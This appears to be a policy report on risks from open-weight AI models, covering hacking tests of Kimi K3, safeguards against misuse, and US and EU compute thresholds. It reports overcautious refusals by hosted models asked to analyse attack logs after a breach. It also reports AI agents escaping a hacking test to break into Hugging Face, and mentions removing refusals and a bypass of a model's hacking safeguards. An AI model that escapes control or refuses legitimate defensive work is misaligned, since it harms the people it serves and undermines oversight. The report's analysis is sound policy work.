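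- No AI. People had textbooks, search engines, hacking tools and human experts before they had language models.

A developer that wants to publish will usually find existing open models the most convenient comparison, because each release tends to be a small step from the last. But if each of ten releases raised the expected harm by 10%, it would reach 2.6 times its starting level, even though no single release looked alarming. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each model.

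A criminal chooses between an open model with its refusals removed and whatever a hosted model will do before its safeguards step in. An open model can therefore add risk even if it is clearly weaker than the best hosted one.

### Hacking: the case of Kimi K3

In July 2026, days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how well the model could hack. They used two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and a model scores points for getting closer to a working attack. The second is a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

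Kimi K3 was clearly better at hacking than other open models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2, the previous best, scored 24%. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

It was still far behind the best hosted models, which reached step 28.5 on average and completed the attack in six or seven out of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, the best hosted models gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not do so in any.

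However, to measure the American hosted models' full capabilities, the testers had switched off external safeguards that are on for ordinary customers. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so its disadvantage for a criminal was smaller than the scores suggest.

Compared with no AI, Kimi K3 could save a skilled attacker many hours and let less skilled attackers attempt attacks that would otherwise be beyond them. The simulated network was an easy target, though, because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through it that was built in deliberately, and the model started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had got it inside. That conclusion does not extend to well-defended systems such as a bank's.

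Open models lag behind hosted ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 performed as well on 70 short hacking tasks as hosted models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a hosted model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that open developers may not repeat the large jump that two hosted models made in April 2026.

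These figures are a little old, since Moonshot has moved on to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and there may be no newer American figures for a while. CAISI has a new name and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### Biology: weaker evidence, larger stakes

The evidence on biological risk is less direct than the evidence on cyberattacks, because nobody can safely run the biological equivalent of an attack on a simulated network. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured how willing the model was to help. That willingness matters little for an open model because users can remove its refusals.

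Before it published GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure ability instead. Its researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared them with other models. These versions did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, and in biology they were at most slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to publish the model. Tse and colleagues cite this work as an example of how to estimate marginal risk.

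That was a sensible way to assess GPT-OSS, but the reassuring result depended on the model being behind the frontier. It also didn't show how much existing models together add to what a person could do with textbooks and a search engine. If they already add a lot, a small further increase is less reassuring.

Publishing a model's weights poses different risks for hacking and for biological weapons. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so an AI agent can do much of the work, and better models lead quite directly to more attacks. Someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model can explain but not supply, so a given model is less likely to lead to an attack. But an outbreak could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and a software update can't fix it. Society might therefore be able to absorb a large increase in hacking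 risk from a release, while even a small increase in biological risk might not be worth taking.

### Who can afford to run the largest models

The best open models are too large for some would-be misusers to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed, and *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives the file size as about 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten are needed just to hold the weights. Running the model takes additional memory, and these chips usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic installation would have sixteen. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, sixteen would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month.

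A teenager working alone is unlikely to pay that, but a gang that extorts millions from companies could, and the sum would be trivial for a government. A group could also lower the cost by sharing one installation among many members or running it only when needed.

Renting an open model by the token is much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network, using 100 million tokens, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices. The same attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But a rented model runs on another company's servers, and that company may be able to see what the customer is doing. For now, someone without much money who wants to misuse the largest open models has to give up some privacy.

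This protection will weaken over time. Engineers can compress a model to fit on fewer chips, usually with some loss of quality, and smaller models often match the large ones of a year or two earlier.

### Safeguards that might last

Since refusals are easy to remove, researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. A person who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing gets access to the knowledge already in its weights. If the relevant biology was never there, they have to train the model on it.

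O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering the text a model learns from. They first used another language model to list technical terms from about 24,000 papers on risky biology. A program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. More than 91% of documents had too few and were kept without further review. In one version of the filter, a small classifier trained to recognise the dangerous topics reviewed the rest. In the strictest version, the program discarded every document it had flagged, about 8% of the main training set. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

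The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, on filtered and unfiltered data. It measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. More importantly, they substantially resisted attempts to put the knowledge back, even when the researchers fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had lasted less than a tenth as long.

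This is the best evidence so far for a safeguard that survives publication, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models were trained on, and a well-funded group could use far more. The filtered models could also use the missing facts when the researchers supplied them alongside a question, as a search tool would. Adding a second type of safeguard helped with this, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

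Filtering also has a commercial drawback, because a vaccine company may want the virology that the public version lacks, and the developer would have to train a second model to offer it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and the AI research company AE Studio, describes a way to avoid training the second model. The method adds small modules to a network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the main network learns only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can switch the module on for approved customers and delete it before publishing the weights.

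Roland and colleagues measure how much a model has lost by comparing it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on everything. If a model without its virology module predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training, its score, which they call the compute ratio, is 0.6. Ideally, the score would be 1 for everything the developer wants to keep and 0 for everything else.

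In a small test on children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep and 0.61 on one it was supposed to lose. Separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 and 0.65. A model that has lost a topic can still score around 0.6 on it because much of predicting any text depends on ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which the model still has.

The researchers then trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The modular method again did about as well as filtering, and one training run could produce all five versions they wanted, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. When half the training data had no subject labels, the modular method did better than filtering. It scored 0.60 on the subjects it was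 supposed to lose, against 0.85 for filtering, where lower is better. This matters because no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

Both methods seemed to work better in larger models. Between 50 million and 5 billion weights, the gap between filtered and ordinary models grew on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. But Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest of these models. Roland and colleagues also did not test how the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, would affect the separation. Their attempts to restore the lost knowledge were fairly weak, using about half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues had used up to 600 times as many.

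*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network process each token. Many of the largest open-weight models use this design, so their developers would find a method that works with it easier to adopt.

Both approaches suit biology better than hacking. A company can sell a good office assistant that has little information about dangerous viruses, but a good programming model must be able to identify how software breaks. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous skill cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. If so, developers may be able to reduce the biological risk of future models they publish, but will find it much harder to reduce the hacking risk.

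### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights argue that openness can improve security. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models of similar ability because attackers already use advanced AI. They add that many outside researchers can inspect an open model and find its flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

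Inspection has clear benefits. AISI uses open weights for some of its own safety research, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study them. But the signatories' comparison with open-source software has limits. A programmer who finds a flaw can often see which line to change, while researchers who find a dangerous ability among a trillion numbers may not know how to remove it. Even if they do, copies of the original weights remain.

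The best-known example of open weights helping defenders comes from an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems and took credentials and some internal data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions and wanted a language model to go through the logs, which meant sending it large amounts of real attack code.

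Hugging Face's team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes the refusals to safeguards that treated analyzing an attack like launching one. The team then switched to a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. This work sent neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials outside the company.

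The case is good evidence that a security team can benefit from having a capable open model ready before it needs one. Filters on a hosted model can't easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and during an incident the team may not have time to dispute a refusal with the provider. Running the model locally also means that logs containing working passwords don't have to be sent to a provider.

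The Hugging Face episode is weaker evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the break-in, not to prevent it, and an attacker could also have used a model that doesn't refuse to handle attack code. A hosted provider could have solved much of the problem by giving approved security teams a version with fewer filters, although the data would then have left the company. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It also has more engineers and computers than most victims of an attack.

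OpenAI later confirmed that its own agents, not an open model, carried out the attack after escaping from a test of their hacking skills. Keeping the weights private did not prevent this, which supports the signatories' point that closed models aren't automatically safe. It also fits the view of Tse and colleagues, who found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes developers more likely to lose control of a model in this way. Publishing weights adds danger mainly through deliberate misuse and accidents after release.

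Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter a few days after it came out. He opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he doubts that broad access will always favour defenders, and his main example is biology. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending a population against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

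In cybersecurity, a model that finds a flaw can also help write the fix, and a company can send that fix to millions of computers in a day. Defenders can therefore make good use of better AI, although attackers still get some time because many organisations are slow to install updates. With a new biological virus, AI may speed up the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. Giving every laboratory in the world a copy of the model would do little to shorten those delays.

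Amodei doesn't show that any current open model could help this much. He treats that as a question to test before release, and Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has a commercial interest in the answer. "Years" is also a little pessimistic for Covid-19. American regulators authorised the first vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, although vaccinating most people took much longer.

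Some defences can also be in place before an outbreak. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and Tse and colleagues list such checks among the measures that would let a society tolerate more capable open models. The checks would help least against an attacker who needs only materials that nobody screens, which is the case that most worries Amodei.

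## Which developers and models the size thresholds cover

Almost none of the models on Hugging Face could help anyone break into a company network or make a weapon, so a law about dangerous models needs a way to pick out the few that could. Lawmakers can choose from four measures: the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, the developer's spending on AI, and what the model can do in tests.

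Most American laws and bills combine a threshold for training compute with one for the company's finances. The heaviest duties apply only to developers above both thresholds, so even a very rich company is exempt from them if its models stay below the compute threshold.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*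 (2026).

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the main differences from California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York also requires large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them. A similar law in Illinois also requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

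A Utah bill with the same thresholds passed a House committee without dissent in 2026. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names the heads of Nvidia and Meta among the signers, but nobody from Amazon.

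The most detailed federal proposal on frontier developers is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
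| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from its own internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the past 36 months | Hire a licensed independent verifier, which reports at least every six months |

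The spending test is new. The sponsors' June draft counted a developer as large if its annual revenue passed $500 million, according to a news story on ArcaMax. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin explained that tying coverage to investment in AI keeps smaller companies out. The spending test is also a better measure for companies like Amazon, whose retail sales alone would pass any revenue test. But a developer has to meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a lab that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

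Spending is harder to measure than revenue. The bill counts money "attributable to" developing, training, securing or evaluating AI, whether or not the company treats it as a long-term investment in its accounts. Nvidia uses the same rented computers to train Nemotron and to test chips, and Amazon trains models in data centres that it also rents to customers. Their accountants would have to decide how much of this shared spending counts.

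### Verifiers and emergency orders

The yearly auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a weak one could pass. The independent verifier does have to judge this, based on whether the developer has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk.

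A new official in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and check that they are independent of the AI industry. After each report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. The verifier cannot veto a release. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. People harmed by a model can sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier could lose its licence but would owe no damages.

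The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. For this purpose, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on its own or escaping its developer's control.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way.

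The emergency power also applies only to models above the compute threshold. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to help people build weapons, the Secretary could not suspend it under this bill and would need authority from another law.

None of this is likely to become law in 2026. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a full House vote in December.

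On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would let stronger state laws stand, whereas the July version would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind on developers. The revision would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The full text was still not public at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

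### Open weights in the bill

The July text has no exemption for open-weight models, and the term does not appear in it. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for use, modification or copying, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. The FRONTIER Act also gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, provided the change calls for a new risk assessment. If Anthropic hosted a frontier model for a year and then decided to publish the weights, it would probably have to issue a second report.

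That duty only requires disclosure. The developer may publish the report at the same time as the weights, so nobody outside the company has time to object before the release becomes irreversible. Some other duties mean less for an open model. The safety framework has to explain how the developer protects "nonpublic" weights, and the duty to report unauthorised access covers little when anyone may download the file.

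The definition of catastrophic risk settles part of the argument about marginal risk because it excludes information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model. An open-weight developer could therefore defend a release by showing that the same information is in a textbook, but not that it is available from another model such as Kimi.

This is less certain because, under another clause, help with making a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that help from a free model is publicly available. A court or a regulation would have to settle the question, and the answer could matter a great deal to a company whose model is only slightly more capable than existing open ones.

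Emergency orders are written to cover more models. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order covers every fine-tuned, compressed or merged version of the model, as well as later models trained largely on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who has already downloaded the weights does not obviously belong to any of these groups. The order could therefore make the developer stop distributing a model without stopping strangers from running their copies.

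### Estimating training compute

Anyone who knows two numbers about a model can estimate the computing behind its main training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

To process one token, the computer multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, for two operations per weight. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it is accurate enough to show whether a model is near a legal threshold.

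Meta has published both numbers for Llama 3.1. All 405 billion weights of its largest version were active for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

So Llama 3.1 used a little over a third of the computing that would bring it under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

Ergo is a sparse model, which means that it uses only some of its weights, about 55 billion, for each token. Suppose that Amazon trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption and not a published figure:

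6 × (55 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25

This is a tenth of the threshold. If Ergo had used all its weights for every token, training it on the same data would have brought the total to about 2 × 10^26, twice the threshold. Even if the assumed token count is wrong, Ergo is probably still below the threshold, because Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to reach it.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also count the computing used in later stages of training. Developers now use a lot of it for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If the assumed token count is right, Amazon would have had to use nine times as much computing on these later stages as on the main run to bring Ergo over the threshold. That seems unlikely, but only Amazon knows how much it used.

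Moonshot's Kimi K3 may also fall below the threshold, although it has 2.8 trillion weights. If it used the same share of its weights as Ergo and was also trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training compute would be about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Both inputs are guesses, but it is quite possible that neither the state laws nor the federal bill would cover Kimi K3, despite its hacking capabilities.

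Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer can copy some of a large model's abilities with relatively little computing by training a small model on its outputs. The bill counts the computing used to train the small model but not the large one. It is unclear whether the computing used to generate the outputs would count.

New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the version of RAISE it passed in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model cost more than $5 million to train. The governor later negotiated a rewrite that brought the law much closer to California's.

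A high compute threshold is defensible because it is meant for the most capable models, and Ergo is far behind them on scientific work. A company also knows how much compute it plans to use before it starts training, so it can prepare for its duties. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold covers a smaller share of capable models each year.

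The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to correct. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the bill tells officials to take efficiency improvements into account. A Senate bill from autumn 2025, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, is a little more flexible. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models the bill covers, but Congress would have to approve it.

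### Rich companies with models below the line

Nvidia, Amazon and Meta would meet any revenue threshold that lawmakers have proposed for whole companies, so whether the rules apply to them depends on how much compute they use, which outsiders mostly do not know. In the table below, "probably" marks an inference from a company's size or from the estimates above. The start-up in the table is a hypothetical company with a few dozen employees that fine-tunes other developers' open models.

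| Developer | Has trained a model above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million a year | AI spending over 36 months | Would meet a capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Unknown; Nemotron 3 Ultra probably below | Yes | Probably above $10 billion | Unknown |
| Amazon | Unknown; Ergo probably below | Yes | Probably above $10 billion | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown; Llama 3.1 below | Yes | Probably above $10 billion | Unknown |
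| Moonshot | Unknown; Kimi K3 possibly below | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on where the line is |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Small start-up | No | No | Below $1 billion | Depends on the model it starts from |

If Amazon has never trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, it is not a frontier developer, regardless of its revenue and spending. It could publish Ergo without having to submit a report under these rules, while a much poorer company that trained a less efficient model above the threshold would have to submit one.

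If Meta's closed Muse Spark took more than 10^26 operations, Meta would probably be a very large frontier developer and would need a verifier. But its safety framework would have to cover only its frontier models. Muse Spark Open, which anyone can download, could fall outside that requirement if it took less computing. The strictest federal duties would then apply to the closed model but not the open one.

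Another House bill has a revenue test that would exclude most open-weight developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in July with a Republican co-sponsor, covers a system if its training compute cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If a company offers the system to others, the bill applies only if the company also earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Nvidia could therefore earn billions from chips that run Nemotron without being covered, because that revenue comes from the chips rather than the model.

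The cost test in that bill is somewhat lower than 10^26 operations at today's prices. An Nvidia H200 can do about 10^15 operations a second at full speed and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At $3 an hour, $100 million pays for about 33 million H200 hours, or roughly 5 × 10^25 operations. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more operations, so the amount of computing needed to meet the cost test will rise even if the law isn't amended.

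### When someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its developer

A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model ends up with a model that took an enormous amount of computing, but another developer did nearly all of it. Fine-tuning Ergo on a billion tokens, for example, would take about 3 × 10^20 operations, or one 300,000th of the threshold.

In California, the start-up is almost certainly not a frontier developer. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used, or intends to use, to train the model, so the computing power used by the original developer does not count toward a later developer's total.

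The federal bill is less clear about whether the start-up is covered. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained" a frontier model using more than 10^26 operations, which most naturally means the entity's own operations. But its definition of a frontier model counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is therefore still a frontier model, and an official could argue that the start-up has trained one. The bill counts only the later changes that "the developer applies", which favours the start-up, but a court could rule either way.

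The lowest tier has no minimum revenue, so if officials took the broader view, a student who published a fine-tuned frontier model would have to issue a report on its risks and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. The June draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, but the July bill applies that figure only to the large tier.

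The narrower view leaves a gap. Suppose one company publishes a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and a second company adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, but neither company is a frontier developer because neither exceeded it alone. Likewise, someone who removes the refusals from an open frontier model and publishes the result would have no duties under the bill, even though this may make the model far more dangerous.

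A model statute by Dean W. Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, defines anyone who fine-tunes a model, or substantially changes its weights in another way, as the developer of the new version. This definition is much clearer, but it would make developers of thousands of hobbyists and small businesses. A legislature that adopted it would need a second test to decide which of them have real duties, and a test based on their own computing or revenue would exempt most of them again.

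### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold would cover models that can do something dangerous, such as completing a simulated attack on a company network without help. It would treat Ergo, Kimi and a distilled model alike, regardless of what they cost to train. It would also cover a version of a model with its refusals removed, whoever published it.

The drawback is that someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it. A developer deciding whether to start a $50 million training run would not know which duties it would face afterward, and developers of harmless models would have to pay for tests too. A serious test of an open-weight model also includes the kind of hostile fine-tuning that OpenAI did before it published GPT-OSS. Companies also have little reason to try hard to get a high score if it brings them new duties.

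Kimi K3 completed such an attack in one of its ten attempts, so it would meet a threshold of "can complete the attack" but not one of "usually completes the attack". A legislature would also have to decide whether success on a network without defenders was enough to justify regulating a model.

Lawmakers could use compute to decide which developers must test their models, then use the test results to decide which of them have further duties. The FRONTIER Act already does a little of this by requiring large developers with a model above 10^26 operations to set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities and check whether their models reach them.

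To cover models like Kimi K3, Congress would have to lower the compute threshold, perhaps to 10^25, the figure the European Union uses. By the estimates above, Llama 3.1 and Kimi K3 would then need testing, and Ergo would be almost exactly at the threshold. More companies would have to pay for tests, but those whose models showed no dangerous abilities would have no further duties.

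## Exemptions for open models in the European Union and the United States

European Union law exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork it requires of other developers, but only if the model was trained with less than 10^25 operations. Above that threshold, developers of open and closed models have the same duties. The United States has no such law. Its government reviews new models under a voluntary scheme that, according to press reports, excludes open models however capable they are.

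### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models and offer them in the EU. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, published guidelines on how it interprets them. It generally counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate text, speech, images or video. Many research models are trained with fewer operations. For example, O'Brien and colleagues used about 2.3 × 10^22 operations for each of the models they trained on filtered data, so the duties would not apply to those models even if the act had no exemption for open models.

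The developer of a general-purpose model has to:

1. write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
2. tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do;
3. adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting owners who opt out of data mining;
4. publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The exemption removes the first two duties and leaves the other two, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies that use open-weight models. A business that can download and examine a model needs less help from its developer. But copyright owners can't tell from the weights whose books or articles the developer trained on, so they still need the summary.

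A developer gets the exemption only if it meets four conditions:

1. The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The Commission accepts a requirement to credit the developer, and narrow limits on dangerous uses. It does not accept a ban on commercial use, limits that start once a user passes a certain size, or a separate commercial licence for particular uses.
2. The weights are public, along with information about the model's architecture and how to use it. The training data can stay private.
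3. The developer does not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. It may sell optional services, such as support, if the free model is fully usable without them.
4. The model does not pose "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it can argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer of a model classified this way must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not need approval before release.

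### Ergo and Nemotron under the European rules

Ergo's licence probably fails the first condition, because it requires companies above a certain size to get a separate commercial licence. According to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*, a company that sells access to AI models needs a separate deal with Amazon if its group earns more than $20 million a year. Without such a deal, a large cloud company can't host Ergo and undercut Amazon. Amazon's acceptable-use policy alone might have met the condition, if it bans only dangerous or illegal uses.

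Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has a much stronger case, because the OpenMDW licence lets people do almost anything with it.

| Condition | Ergo | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Free to use, change and share | Probably fails | Passes |
| Weights, architecture and instructions public | Probably passes | Passes |
| No charge for the model | Probably passes, since paying for Bedrock is optional | Probably passes |
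| No systemic risk | Too close to call | Unknown |

The exemption would save Nvidia little work, because it has already published its training data and methods. Amazon would save more, because it has kept its data and training code private, but it probably doesn't qualify. For both companies, the paperwork would cost little compared with training.

Passing the threshold of 10^25 operations would matter more. If Amazon did train Ergo on 30 trillion tokens, the main run was about 1% below the threshold. The EU also counts later training and the computing used to generate artificial training data, so almost any reinforcement learning would push Ergo over. Nemotron 3 Ultra would reach the threshold at about the same number of tokens if it uses a tenth of its weights for each token. Amazon could still argue that Ergo's weak results on scientific research show that it doesn't belong with the most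 capable models.

The guidelines are clearer about fine-tuning than the FRONTIER Act is. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Ergo, that threshold would be about ten thousand times the compute needed to fine-tune it on a billion tokens. Nearly every business that adapts an open model therefore avoids these duties.

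The Commission's main proposal to amend the act, the "digital omnibus" of November 2025, focused on delaying rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and left the exemption for open models unchanged. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer now risks a fine if it wrongly assumes that its licence qualifies for the exemption.

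### A voluntary order and a compulsory one

American policy is harder to describe because the government has published only part of it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI, which the Federal Register published in full as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The order requires security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

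Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which they choose together with the government. The order does not mention open weights. According to the order, its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

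That clause limits only one section of the order. The government kept all its powers under other laws and used one of them ten days later.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to cut off access for every foreign national, including those in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. It understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic objected that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

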